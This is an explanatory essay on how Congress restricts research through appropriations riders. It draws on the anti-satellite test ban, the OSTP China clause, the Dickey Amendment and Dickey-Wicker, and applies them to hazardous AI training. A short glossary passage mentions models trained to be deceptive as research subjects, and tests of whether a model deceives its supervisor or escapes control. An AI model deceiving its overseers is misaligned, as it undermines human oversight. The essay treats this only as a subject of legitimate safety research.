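# Can Congress cut off money for dangerous AI training without cutting off AI safety research?

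## How Congress restricts research by restricting money

A funding restriction is a clause in a United States law that forbids federal agencies to spend money on a named activity. It typically opens with the words "none of the funds". Congress has written such clauses against gun control advocacy, research that destroys human embryos, certain nuclear weapons and a government data mining programme. A 2026 proposal would do the same for military artificial intelligence. The activity usually stays legal, so a company or university can continue it with its own money. A federal agency may even keep its legal authority to do the work but have no money for it.

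### Authorising and appropriating

Under the Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". Congress works in two steps, authorisation and appropriation. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) traces this separation to House and Senate rules rather than the Constitution. An authorisation sets up an agency or programme and defines what it may do. It can also set policies and restrictions, but it provides no money. An appropriation lets an agency spend a stated sum on stated purposes, usually for one year. The House put the separation into its rules in 1837, after members complained that long debates over new laws were delaying spending bills, and the Senate followed in 1850.

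Congress can put a restriction in an authorising law, where it can last indefinitely, or attach it to a spending bill as a rider. Congress has to pass spending bills in some form every year to keep the government open, but it does not have to pass a free-standing bill on AI. Chamber rules discourage members from writing policy into spending bills. This favours clauses that only withhold money, because they look more like decisions about money than clauses that outlaw conduct do.

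An appropriation is legal authority to spend money, with no cash set aside behind it, according to *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016). This is the standard manual on the subject, published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The authority is limited in purpose, time and amount. A standing law known as the purpose statute requires agencies to use an appropriation only for the purposes Congress specified. A funding restriction narrows those purposes, and it can do so without changing the amount.

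### One clause, word by word

In April 2011, Congress barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, a small body that advises the president, from working with China. GAO later ruled on the clause, section 1340 of that year's spending act, so there is a good record of what its words meant in practice.

The clause begins, "None of the funds made available by this division may be used", so it covers only the money in one division of one act. It does not cover private money, state money, or federal money from any other act. It also restricts only the two agencies it names. The Treasury and the State Department, which convened some of the talks that later caused the trouble, could therefore keep meeting Chinese officials.

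The clause forbids using the money to "develop, design, plan, promulgate, implement, or execute" any policy, programme, order or contract to work with China or a Chinese-owned company "bilaterally in any way". The list of verbs covers preparation as well as execution, down to the hours an employee spends on briefing papers. "Bilaterally" narrows the ban, since on a plain reading it excludes a conference of twenty countries, but "in any way" removes any minimum size. The only exception is for activities that Congress "specifically authorized" in a later law, so no official could grant a waiver. The clause gives no end date, which for a rider normally means that it lasts one fiscal year.

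An older case shows how much the effect of a ban depends on how it describes the activity. In December 1985 Congress banned tests of the Air Force's new anti-satellite missile against objects in space until 30 September 1986. The Air Force had planned at least two tests against balloons in orbit. According to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*, it now wanted to run two or three different tests in the meantime to keep up momentum. *AF Tests New Anti-Satellite Weapon With Shot at Star* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that an F-15 fighter launched the missile at a distant star in August 1986, and that the Air Force declared the test successful and legal. The ban stopped the tests it named, but development of the weapon continued, and a ban that named one type of AI training run would invite a similar workaround.

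### Which money, and for how long

When a spending restriction refers to "this Act", it may cover only part of the statute that contains it. Congress increasingly passes several of the twelve regular appropriations bills as one large statute, with a division for each. Section 3 of one such package, from January 2026, limited each reference to "this Act" to the division in which it appears, according to the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mr. Cole* (2026). If a rider in the defence division barred the use of "funds made available by this Act" for hazardous AI training, it would not apply to the Department of Energy, which owns several of the world's largest supercomputers but gets its money from a different bill.

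The phrase "this or any other Act" closes that gap, but only for the year. The anti-satellite ban used a version of the phrase, and in 1986 GAO considered whether it had made the ban permanent. GAO concluded that the words extended the ban to other money available during fiscal 1986 but had no effect after that. Stiff (2021), in *Regular Appropriations Acts*, reports this decision and later court decisions that follow its reasoning.

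Courts presume that everything in an annual spending act expires with the year. To overcome that presumption, Congress has to write "words of futurity", most often "hereafter", or a formula such as "fiscal year 2009 and thereafter". Even these can fail. In 2002 a federal appeals court held that a ban on spending for one kind of housing aid covered only the money in the act that contained it, although the clause included both "any other Act" and "hereafter". Renewing a clause does not help show that it is permanent either, because judges reason that Congress would not re-enact a clause it believed to be permanent. When renewal stops, the restriction ends. Stiff gives the example of a mine safety commission that regained certain enforcement powers as soon as a new spending act omitted the limitation that had removed them. So a rider's opponents can try to remove it every year, and its supporters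 can try to improve its wording, which matters in a field that changes as fast as AI.

A funding restriction alone also leaves the underlying law in force. The Affordable Care Act required the government to make certain payments to health insurers, and Congress later barred the use of appropriated funds for those payments. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the government still owed them. By the same reasoning, if an earlier law directed an agency to build an AI system, a rider against it would cut off the money without repealing the instruction, which would apply again when the rider lapsed.

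### Committee reports

Congress gives agencies many of its instructions about money in the reports and explanatory statements that the appropriations committees publish with each bill, rather than in the law itself. Neither house votes on these documents and the president doesn't sign them, so, as Stiff explains, report language alone is not legally binding. In 2013 Congress appropriated $500,000 for the FBI to review how it had carried out the recommendations of the 9/11 Commission. The explanatory statement told the FBI to send the committees a report that considered any new evidence. When private plaintiffs sued because the report had left out evidence they thought important, the court found that the FBI had never had a legal duty to write one, because the act had only funded a review.

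Congress can get around this by clearly referring in the act itself to an existing document and giving its contents legal effect. GAO and the Justice Department both treat those contents as binding, though their effect depends largely on the exact wording of the reference. Section 4 of the January 2026 package gives its explanatory statement the same effect, for allocating funds, as the joint statement of a House–Senate conference committee. This raises the statement's legal status only slightly, because a federal appeals court held in *Roeder v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) that a joint statement of this sort lacked the force of law.

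Most of what Congress has recently written about AI in its spending packages has this weaker status. *Congress Enacts AI Provisions in Five-Bill Spending Package* (Pagano, Rickhoff and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven AI provisions in the package that the House passed on 3 February 2026. Ten come from explanatory statements, and the one in the text of the bill concerns a study of wearable medical devices. The statements direct the Treasury Department to report on its use of AI in sanctions work, but only encourage the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effect on jobs. Agencies seldom ignore either kind of instruction, since the committees that write the reports also write the next budget. But a promise to protect AI safety research would depend on goodwill if it appeared only in a committee report.

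### Why officials avoid doubtful spending

Three weeks after the China clause became law, the director of the White House science office met China's science minister in Washington. He also spoke at a wider economic dialogue, and his office hosted a dinner for the Chinese guests. The office put the total cost at about $3,500, including nine employees' time. Representative Frank Wolf, who had put the clause into the bill, asked GAO for an opinion.

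GAO found two violations, and Armstrong (2011), one of its senior lawyers, explained the reasoning to a House subcommittee in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. The talks broke the clause, which the office did not deny. They also broke the Antideficiency Act, which forbids any federal officer or employee to spend, or commit the government to spend, more than the available appropriation. When Congress bars a use of money, the amount available for that use is zero, so any spending on it, even on a dinner, is too much. The agency must then report its violation to the president and to Congress, and the January 2026 statement also directs agencies to send the appropriations committees a copy at the same time.

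The Justice Department disagreed. Its lawyers advised that Congress could not use a spending clause to stop the president from choosing his own agents for diplomacy, and the office's director relied on that advice when he defended the meetings, according to SpaceNews. GAO declined to rule on the constitutional question. Its opinions carry weight, but Saturno notes that neither the executive branch nor the courts regard them as binding. A budget cut was the greater threat to the office. In July, before GAO had finished, the House Appropriations Committee had approved a bill to give the office $3 million instead of $6.6 million. Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* quotes the appropriators' complaint about the office's "disregard" for the ban.

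The White House office defied the clause because it had a constitutional argument and the Justice Department's support. A manager of computer science research grants has neither. If she approves a project that an auditor later judges to be forbidden, her agency reports a violation to Congress. If she rejects a lawful project, only the applicant suffers. These incentives make a vague restriction likely to stop more work than its text forbids. People drop lawful work because they fear somebody might judge it forbidden, a chilling effect that critics attribute to the 1996 Dickey Amendment on gun research. The China case shows how the legal risk arises, but does not itself prove that officials avoid that risk.

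### Earmarks, and money that stays unspent

Unlike a restriction, an earmark legally requires an agency to spend a sum on a stated purpose. For AI, the obvious use would be to fund safety research. A restriction might also contain a safety exception, which keeps named safety work lawful and fundable. The exception only removes an obstacle to funding, so an agency could comply with it fully while paying for no safety research.

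An earmark does not guarantee that researchers receive the money either, because executive branch officials must first invite proposals, choose among them and sign grants or contracts, and most appropriations expire. Withholding money that Congress has provided is called impoundment. Congress legislated on it in the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974, and the dispute revived in 2025 and 2026. On 23 January 2026 the president signed the bill that funds the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and NASA. A month later the Federation of American Scientists (2026) wrote in *Gil on the Hill February 2026* that the dispute had shifted to how much of the money would be spent and how, and that the impoundment fight was testing relations between Congress and the executive "in unprecedented ways".

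If a law both restricts funding for hazardous AI training and earmarks money for safety research, the restriction is easier to carry out. An agency can obey it by doing nothing, but spending the earmark takes months of work from people who may not want to do it. An administration with no interest in AI safety could fully comply with the restriction and let the safety money lapse.

Loose drafting makes that easier. The Federation of American Scientists' tracker of the fiscal 2024 bills lists a House provision of "up to $20M" for National Science Foundation research on AI explainability, or making a model's outputs understandable to people. "Up to" sets only a ceiling, so an agency could have stayed within it by spending nothing. The provision also came from explanatory materials. The $135 million that Congress continued in 2026 for data science at the National Institutes of Health likewise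 appears in an explanatory statement, as Pagano and colleagues note, so whether it binds depends on how the act refers to that statement.

### The work a restriction would have to sort

AI training uses a mass of data to produce a working model. A model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer repeatedly adjusts during training so that the model's outputs score better on some measure. The language models behind chatbots are first trained to predict the next fragment of text. Later rounds reward answers that people or automatic checks prefer. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Hazardous training is training that gives a model, or is likely to give it, capabilities that could cause mass harm or escape human control.

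Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For common language model designs, engineers estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion fragments, needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Compute measures the size of a training run and is only a rough guide to the danger of the resulting model, but it is tempting as a legal threshold because an auditor can check it against the hardware and the running time.

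Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it consists of training models. Researchers change the data or the rewards and check whether the model behaves better. Some deliberately train a model to have a bad trait, such as deceptiveness, so they can study the trait and test remedies. They call such a model a "model organism," after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

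Evaluation means testing what a model can do, including anything dangerous, and how it tends to behave. A tester might ask a model to break into a computer network, or check whether it deceives the person supervising it. Testers sometimes give a model extra tools or training first to find the upper limit of its abilities.

Interpretability research studies how a model computes its outputs. Researchers record the numbers that pass through a model as it runs, look for patterns that match recognisable concepts, and alter those patterns to see whether the output changes as they predicted. They need access to the model's parameters, but they can often use a model that someone else has trained.

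Congress has never had to separate dangerous AI training from AI safety research in a long-standing funding restriction, but it has drawn comparable lines in other fields of research. Each of those cases offers evidence on whether the restriction stopped what it targeted and what happened to related safety work.

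## The 1996 Dickey Amendment and gun violence research

The Dickey Amendment bars federal health agencies from spending money to advocate gun control, but it has never barred them from studying gun violence. When Congress passed it in 1996, it covered only the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC then cut back its firearm research, and Congress gave the agency no new money for that research until fiscal 2020. Congress also redirected the CDC's gun research money to another subject in 1996, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline the amendment caused.

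### A study of homicides at home

In the early 1990s, researchers began to treat gun violence as a public health problem. The CDC turned its violence prevention division into a centre for injury prevention in 1992, and studies it funded soon drew attention to guns. In the best known, published in 1993, Arthur Kellermann and his colleagues compared the victims of 444 homicides in homes with 388 neighbours of the same sex, race and age range. They recorded gun ownership, drug and alcohol problems, and other risks, and found that homes with a gun had a higher risk of homicide.

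Gun rights advocates rejected the inference. The economist John Lott explained why to a House subcommittee in *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms* (Lott, 2019). He argued that people who died in the past year will have spent more time in hospital than their neighbours, but only because they were ill. Likewise, people may buy a gun because they expect an attack. He added that the gun kept in the home was the murder weapon in only eight of the 444 cases. His first point is about a familiar weakness of studies that compare victims with neighbours, and researchers normally respond with a better study. The National Rifle Association (NRA) instead accused the CDC of bias and lobbied Congress to close the centre.

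Critics could also cite CDC staff. NSSF (2019), the gun industry's trade association, quotes CDC official Patrick O'Carroll as planning to "systematically build a case that owning firearms causes deaths". The centre survived, but Representative Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican, proposed restricting its funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019) quotes him telling the House in July 1996 that the CDC's earlier recommendations on firearms showed "an emotional antigun agenda".

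Dickey's clause became law that September in the spending act for fiscal 1997. It provided that none of the money for "injury prevention and control" at the CDC "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". The clause does not define "promote" or "gun control", and does not mention research or data collection. Its supporters also say that it did not prohibit research. *CDC Statements Resurrect Concerns Over Agency's Past Anti-gun Advocacy*, an article in the NRA magazine America's 1st Freedom, says that Congress "never banned research into the misuse of firearms".

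### Where the $2.6 million went

The CDC had reportedly spent $2.6 million on gun violence research in the year before the clause. An early version of the 1997 spending bill would have cut the agency's budget by the same amount. The Congressional Research Service found that the final act left the money in place, though accounts such as *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* state that Congress made the cut. The accompanying conference report directed the $2.6 million to research on traumatic brain injuries.

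Gun researchers lost their funding either way. But the instruction appeared in a report, which does not normally bind an agency, so the CDC may have been legally free to keep funding gun research while obeying the Dickey Amendment. That would have meant defying the committees that wrote its budget, in a year when the NRA's allies had already tried to shut down one of its centres. The purpose of the instruction would have been clear to the CDC, because the sum matched its gun research budget to the dollar.

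### Why officials kept away

Twenty years later, CDC officials explained how they read the clause for GAO's *Personal Firearms* (2017), a report on safe gun storage. According to the Congressional Research Service, which quotes the report, the CDC took the clause as a ban on advocacy and did not think it restricted research or the collection of injury data. Officials said they limited firearm research because the 1997 budget had fallen by the amount the CDC used to spend on it, and because they learned that further cuts were possible if the research continued.

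Experts who spoke to KFF Health News recalled that CDC officials read the clause more broadly, as a ban on funding any gun research. Allen Rostron, a law professor who has written about the amendment, told the outlet that agencies avoided research that somebody might see as a violation. The two accounts are compatible, because an official can believe that a study is lawful and still expect a member of Congress to claim that it isn't. The officials who spoke to GAO also had an interest in saying that their agency had read the law correctly all along.

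The word "promote" makes it easy to claim that a grant violated the amendment. A grants officer has to approve a study before anyone knows its results, so the officer can't tell from the proposal whether the grant will later look like a violation. Nobody will accuse the CDC of promoting gun control if the study finds that guns in the home make people safer, but if it finds the opposite, as Kellermann's did, gun control groups will cite it when they lobby legislators. Gary Kleck, a criminologist whose work the NRA cites against the CDC, told KFF Health News that the agency could fund "any honest research that was not rigged" to help gun control. That is a fair reading of the clause, but it gives the officer little assurance, because the NRA's complaint was that the CDC's research was rigged.

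Officials probably feared budget cuts more than the legal penalties. An employee who wilfully breaks the Antideficiency Act risks a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison, and an agency can suspend or dismiss an employee for any violation. An agency that is unsure whether a study is legal can ask GAO for a decision in advance, and the Congressional Research Service uses a doubtful CDC gun study as its example. A favourable decision would settle the legal question for that study but would not protect the agency's next budget. David Hemenway, who directs an injury research centre at Harvard, said in remarks collected by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health that if the CDC did any gun research, the appropriations committee would summon it and threaten to eliminate large amounts of its funding. Mark Rosenberg, who used to run the CDC's injury centre, said that cutting the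 grants had "terrorized people".

Officials also changed which questions they would fund. Daniel Webster, a gun policy researcher at Johns Hopkins, told MPR News (*Proposed budget allows CDC to study gun violence, researchers skeptical*, 2018) that the CDC would look at uncontroversial measures, such as mediating disputes between gangs, but not at other kinds of intervention. A CDC-funded study of Wilmington, Delaware, published in 2015, fits his description. It traced the histories of young men involved in gun crime and suggested life skills training, job support and foster care. Counting grants or papers would include this study as gun research but would not show which questions went unstudied.

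The loss of researchers probably did the most lasting harm. A researcher who entered the field around 2010 said in The Politic's *The Right to Research* that she could count the people working full time on gun violence in public health on "less than two hands". A field that small has few people to train students or review proposals, and new money cannot quickly replace the researchers it lost.

Some critics of the clause may have added to the fear by exaggerating what it banned. The American Medical Association campaigned against a law "prohibiting" CDC gun research. *The AMA Should Forget the Dickey Amendment*, a post on a Harvard blog, replied that no such prohibition existed and that the misconception might create barriers to research. A cautious official who hears from both gun groups and doctors that gun research is dangerous for the CDC has little reason to read the statute closely.

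### A wider clause and, later, new money

In the spending law for fiscal 2012, passed in December 2011, Congress extended the restriction to the whole Department of Health and Human Services, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Later versions apply to money "made available in this title" and bar its use "in whole or in part" to advocate or promote gun control. NIH told GAO that it did not find the clause that limiting and continued to support a broad range of violence prevention research, including work on firearm safety.

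The political signals about gun violence research changed while the amendment's wording stayed the same. In January 2013, a month after the Sandy Hook school shooting, President Obama directed the CDC and other health agencies to study the causes of gun violence. Dickey himself changed his mind. "I have regrets," he told The Huffington Post in 2015, and said he wished the research had continued. But Congress still had not appropriated money for the CDC to do it.

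In March 2018, after more mass shootings and large student protests, Congress added a sentence to the explanatory statement for that year's spending act. It recorded the health secretary's view that "the CDC has the authority to conduct research on the causes of gun violence". A Democratic congresswoman who had worked for the sentence said it essentially repealed the restriction, but researchers told PolitiFact that this went too far. The clause remained in the act, and Congress provided no money with the new sentence. Webster told MPR News that he was "not particularly optimistic" about change.

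Congress provided the money in the spending deal of December 2019. The House had sought $50 million for gun violence research and settled for $25 million, according to Connecticut Public (2019). The article quoted the physician Megan Ranney as saying that this was the CDC's first such appropriation in 23 years. Congress split the money equally between the CDC and NIH and kept the Dickey Amendment. Rosenberg thought the amendment now made the research easier to support, because members could tell voters that they had funded it while ensuring that none of the money would promote gun control.

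### What the studies of its effect measured

Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes*, compared gun violence with the other leading causes of death in the United States, thirty in all. For each cause they collected the death rate, the number of medical publications from 2004 to 2015 and the federal research money awarded in those years. They then fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales:

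log(research funding) = a + b × log(death rate)

The line predicts research funding for a cause of death from the number of people it kills. For gun violence it predicted $1.4 billion, but the database recorded only $22 million, or 1.6% of that amount. A second line predicted 38,897 publications on gun violence, and Stark and Shah found 1,738. Sepsis, which killed about as many people, received more than a hundred times as much funding.

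This is strong evidence that federal agencies neglected gun research, but it does not show why. All the data come from after 1996, so they cannot be compared with an earlier period. Research on falls received even less money per death than research on gun violence, though no funding restriction applied to it. Stark and Shah note that injury research in general lacks support. Lott also objects that deaths are a poor guide to how much research a subject needs. A drug trial needs laboratories and patients, whereas a criminologist can often work from existing police data. This might justify some of the sixtyfold gap, but hardly all of it.

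Ted Alcorn of Everytown for Gun Safety, a group that campaigns for gun control, identified more than 2,000 articles on gun violence published between 1960 and 2014. In an interview about the study, *Research Into Gun Violence Plunged Over 15 Year Period* (Alcorn, 2016), he reported that gun violence's share of all scientific research fell by 64% in the fifteen years after the mid-1990s. Everytown's press release, *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research After Congress* (2016), misreported this as a 64% fall in the number of articles. The number rose until about 1999 and then stayed level until 2012, according to the summary of Alcorn's results in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* (Chien, Gakh and colleagues, 2020).

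Lott's count of medical journal articles on firearms is also roughly flat between 1996 and 2012, and he concludes that the Dickey Amendment did not reduce research. But he reports that medical articles on all subjects increased by 133% over the same period, which means the share about firearms fell by about 57%. Lott and Alcorn used different databases but seem to describe much the same trend. They disagree about whether gun research would have grown with the rest of medicine without the amendment.

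Chien and colleagues searched for gun violence papers in the clinical, life and social sciences and used a statistical method to find the years when the trend changed direction. Gun violence's share of publications grew by about 18% a year from 1984 to 1996 and showed no clear trend from 1996 to 2002. It then shrank by 8.4% a year until 2011, falling by more than half in total, before growing by 20% a year to 2018.

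These dates fit the clause less well than they first appear to. The money it restricted became available in October 1996, and Lott allows about three years for a grant to lead to a publication. Growth stopped in 1996, which is too early for the clause to explain, although the method could easily misplace a turning point by a year or two. The recovery began in about 2011, just as Congress was extending the clause to every federal health agency. Research in social and behavioural science also fell significantly, by nearly 10% a year, although the clause applied to a health agency. The decline from 2002 could have happened because the field had stopped attracting young researchers, or it could have had causes other than federal policy.

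Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues came closest to a proper comparison in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action*. They tracked papers on firearms and young people before and after 1996, alongside research on other causes of death in the same age group. According to Stark and Shah, they found that gun publications increased between 1991 and 2010, but by less than expected. This supports the view that something held back gun research in particular. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the clause's wording from the effect of transferring the $2.6 million, because Congress did both at once.

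### Separating the words from the money

Congress did not treat all agencies alike. The clause did not apply to the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the Justice Department. Congress extended it to NIH fifteen years after applying it to the CDC, and did not cut a matching sum from NIH's budget. From fiscal 2020, both health agencies were subject to the clause but also received money dedicated to gun violence research.

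| Agency and period | Did the clause apply? | Money for gun research | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, 1997–2019 | Yes | Congress steered $2.6 million elsewhere, and officials expected further cuts | The CDC limited its firearm research |
| NIH, 2012–2018 | Yes | No matching transfer | Low funding at first, then a steep rise from 2015 |
| National Institute of Justice, 1997–2019 | No | No matching transfer | Grants continued and reached $3.3 million in 2016 |
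| CDC and NIH, from 2020 | Yes | $25 million a year set aside | A large increase in funding and papers |

NIH is the most useful case. Lott's figures, from a database of federal grants, show $7.6 million for firearms research from 2011 to 2014, nearly all of it from NIH, and $43.2 million from 2015 to 2018. Funding rose more than fivefold while the Dickey Amendment remained in force. An agency that wanted to fund this research and had the president's encouragement could do so under the clause.

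But the same figures also contain some evidence that the wording deterred officials even where no budget cut came with it. Subtracting Lott's total for 2011–2014 from his total for 2008–2014 leaves about $13.3 million for 2008–2010, or $4.4 million a year. The average then dropped to $1.9 million a year, around the time Congress extended the clause to NIH. The totals cover only 58 projects over seven years, though, so one or two large grants could account for much of the change. Lott's totals are also hard to reconcile with the $22 million that Stark and Shah found for 2004 to 2015, so the two searches must have used different definitions of gun research.

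In *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected papers that acknowledged federal money. Health agencies supported 38 of these papers between 1985 and 1996, 145 between 1997 and 2013, and 154 between 2014 and 2019, or about three, nine and 26 a year. This increase is hard to reconcile with the "two-decade hiatus" in federal funding that the paper describes in its introduction. Authors used to disclose their funders less often, which probably explains some of the early rise. Lott found that 8.5% of firearms papers published before 2000 named any source of funding, compared with 18.2% of later ones.

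After Congress set money aside, the number of health-funded papers reached 63 a year between 2020 and 2022, though the clause had not changed. In those years NIH awarded an average of about $33.5 million annually for firearm injury research and the CDC about $16.3 million, according to Lin and colleagues' table. This evidence suggests that most of the damage at the CDC came from the lack of money and the fear of losing more, and that the clause contributed mainly by making that fear plausible.

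### Other funders

Lott responds that researchers never depended on federal grants. He found that only 3.2% of firearms papers between 1992 and 2013 acknowledged federal support. By late 2013 one group of donors, the Fund for a Safer Future, had assembled $16 million. California later committed $5 million and New Jersey $2 million, and in 2018 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, announced a $20 million fund.

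Nearly all of this money arrived after 2012, so it cannot have made up for the CDC's withdrawal in the fifteen years before. The 3.2% figure is weak evidence, because 85% of the papers named no funder, and some of their authors may have had federal grants. Lott does show that outside money could eventually sustain the field. He also complains that part of the Fund for a Safer Future's money went to campaigning for stronger gun laws. If he is right, the restriction left more of the research to funders who were free to do what Dickey had objected to.

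Other funders did not pay for the same research either. The National Institute of Justice kept making grants, but Lin and colleagues found that only four of the 60 papers it supported dealt with suicide, compared with 57% of papers funded by health agencies. The institute's research tends to concern policing and crime, so a study of how doctors might help suicidal patients store their guns would be an odd fit. When Congress discourages one agency from studying a subject, another may keep funding the parts that suit its own mission, leaving the rest unfunded.

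### The position in 2025 and 2026

The dedicated money has survived so far. In 2024 the House Appropriations Committee voted 31 to 25 for a fiscal 2025 bill that would have ended it at both the CDC and NIH, according to the American Public Health Association's statement *House Appropriations Bill Would Eliminate Funding for Crucial Firearm Injury and Mortality*. For fiscal 2026 Congress again provided $12.5 million to each agency. In May 2026, as Congress began work on the fiscal 2027 bills, the AAMC, which represents American medical schools, and about 400 other organisations asked for $35 million for the CDC, $25 million for NIH and $1 million for the National Institute of Justice.

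The CDC's injury centre also lost staff in the federal layoffs of April 2025. Layoffs can undo an appropriation without a vote in Congress. That month NRA-ILA (2025), the NRA's lobbying arm, complained that the agency had "worked its way back into the firearm issue" since the 1990s.

Supporters of the research are trying to give it a firmer basis in law. The *National Gun Violence Research Act of 2025* (2025), Representative Valerie Foushee's bill in the U.S. House, includes a finding that spending provisions since 1996 have had a chilling effect on gun research funding "across the Federal Government". That finding is well supported for the CDC but doubtful for NIH after 2014. The National Institute of Justice was never subject to the clause and kept making grants.

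### The same wording in an AI law

If Congress borrowed the Dickey Amendment's wording and barred the use of federal money to "advocate or promote" hazardous AI training, an agency could no longer pay for a report urging laboratories to do such training, or perhaps for a conference where officials praised it. The agency could still pay a contractor to do the training, because the wording restricts only what the government may argue for with public money. To stop the training, the clause would have to bar funding for the training itself.

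A closer copy of the Dickey Amendment would bar the use of federal money to advocate or promote AI regulation. That would also leave training alone, but it could put evaluation researchers in Kellermann's position. Suppose a federally funded team tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, and finds that it can. Supporters of regulation will cite the result, and a hostile member of Congress can ask why taxpayers are funding their campaign. The official who approved the test could not have known the result in advance. Next time, she could avoid the problem by funding work on the model's speed or accuracy, which nobody is likely to mistake for advocacy.

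## The ban on federal money for embryo research

The Dickey-Wicker Amendment bars federal health agencies from paying for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Congress first passed it in 1996, the same year as the gun research clause, and has renewed it every year since. Both are named after Representative Jay Dickey. Scientists obtain embryonic stem cells by destroying an embryo, but they can then study the cells for years without destroying another. The government and its critics therefore disagreed for more than a decade about whether the ban on funding the destruction of embryos also covered later research on the cells.

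### What Congress banned

The clause applies to money in the annual bill that funds the departments of Labor, Health and Human Services (HHS), and Education. It bars spending that money on "the creation of a human embryo or embryos for research purposes", or on "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed, discarded", or knowingly put at more risk than federal rules allow in research on foetuses in the womb. Unlike the gun clause, it defines its main term, "embryo", as "any organism" that comes from human eggs, sperm or body cells by fertilisation, cloning or any other means.

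Congress was mainly thinking about fertility research. In 1994 an NIH advisory panel had recommended federal funding for some studies of embryos left over from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory. In *Sherley v. Sebelius* (2011), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit concluded that Congress had acted chiefly to stop President Clinton from following the panel's advice. When Congress acted, nobody could yet keep human embryonic stem cells alive and stable in the laboratory. But the panel had expected that somebody would, and Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the case, saw no reason to assume that Congress had overlooked the possibility.

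In 1998, a team at the University of Wisconsin succeeded in growing stem cells from human embryos. Researchers remove the inner mass of about 30 cells from an early embryo, which destroys the embryo, and put the cells in a culture where they keep dividing without turning into any particular tissue. Scientists call this process derivation and the resulting supply of identical cells a stem cell line. They can take cells from a line without using it up and turn them into nearly any of the 200 or so types of human cell. The universities that keep most of the lines supply them to other laboratories, usually for a small fee. One derivation can therefore support hundreds of projects by people who have never handled an embryo.

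### The Rabb memorandum

NIH's director, Harold Varmus, asked the health department's lawyers whether his agency could fund work on the new cells. The general counsel, Harriet Rabb (1999), replied in *Federal Funding for Research Involving Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* that it could. She noted that the department had not paid for the Wisconsin research. The amendment defines an embryo as an organism, but no law defines "organism", so Rabb turned to a scientific dictionary, which described an organism as an individual able to carry out all the functions of life. A stem cell cannot do that, and it would not grow into a human being even if placed in a uterus. Rabb concluded that a stem cell is not an embryo and that the ban did not apply to research using one.

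She also cited a Senate hearing from the previous month, at which Senator Tom Harkin had asked the expert witnesses whether stem cells were organisms. All who answered said no, including Richard Doerflinger, who worked in the pro-life office of the Catholic bishops' conference.

Opponents could accept all of this and still object to how scientists obtained the cells. In February 1999 members of Congress (1999) told the health secretary that NIH was about to fund research that "relies on" the destruction of embryos. Seventy representatives asked her to overrule the decision, according to Baptist Press. HHS (1999) replied to Dickey that Rabb had used the definition of an embryo "provided in the statute itself". This was true, but it did not answer the objection, because Rabb had not explained whether "research in which" embryos "are destroyed" includes the derivation that supplied the cells.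 The later lawsuit depended on that question.

### Three presidents and one clause

NIH issued funding rules based on Rabb's opinion in 2000 but paid for no projects before Clinton left office. President Bush told the agency not to use them. In August 2001 he allowed grants only for work on about 60 stem cell lines that already existed. A cut-off date partly meets the objection that Rabb left unanswered, because grants limited to existing lines give nobody a reason to destroy another embryo. But it also meant that federally funded scientists had to keep using the 2001 lines until 2009, even if somebody had since derived better ones.

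President Obama removed the cut-off date in March 2009. That July, NIH replaced it with rules about where a stem cell line came from. The line had to come from an embryo that a clinic had created for reproduction and the patients no longer needed. The donors had to consent in writing and could not be paid. For new donations, clinics had to keep decisions about treatment separate from decisions about research.

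Congress renewed the amendment unchanged throughout these years. In 2001 a House committee report stated that the clause should not limit research that followed Bush's policy. Under the same wording, the government could fund no stem cell research, fund work on 60 lines, or fund work on any line that met NIH's ethical rules, depending on the president's view of the research.

### Two readings of "research"

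James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, two scientists who work only with adult stem cells, sued the government in August 2009. A district judge dismissed the case because he thought they had no right to bring it, but the appeals court held that they could sue because they competed for NIH grants with scientists who used embryonic cells. Competitors for a grant can therefore enforce a funding restriction in court, in addition to pressure from auditors and appropriations committees. If Congress restricted AI training, a team that had lost a grant competition might sue, arguing that the winning safety project was illegal.

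In August 2010 the district judge ordered NIH to stop funding embryonic stem cell research while the case continued. His order would have cut off scientists' funding partway through multiyear projects. The appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and overturned it in April 2011, by two votes to one.

The plaintiffs argued that research is a long process that starts with deriving the cells, and that each scientist who later uses them is continuing the same investigation. Nobody can study embryonic stem cells unless somebody has destroyed an embryo, so on this view all such studies count as research in which embryos are destroyed. Henderson found support for this in the structure of the clause. The first part bans a single act, the "creation" of embryos for research. She reasoned that if Congress had wanted the second part to ban only a single act too, it could have banned the destruction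 of embryos for research, but it banned "research" in which they are destroyed. The clause also refers to a federal regulation that uses the word "research", which the rules define as "a systematic investigation", including development, testing and evaluation.

The government relied on the grammar of the ban, because Congress had written "research in which" embryos "are" destroyed, rather than research for which embryos were destroyed. NIH also has to decide about a project before it begins, so it looks at what the applicants propose to do. It must reject an application to derive new cells, because that would destroy embryos, but a project that orders cells from a university's existing line will destroy none.

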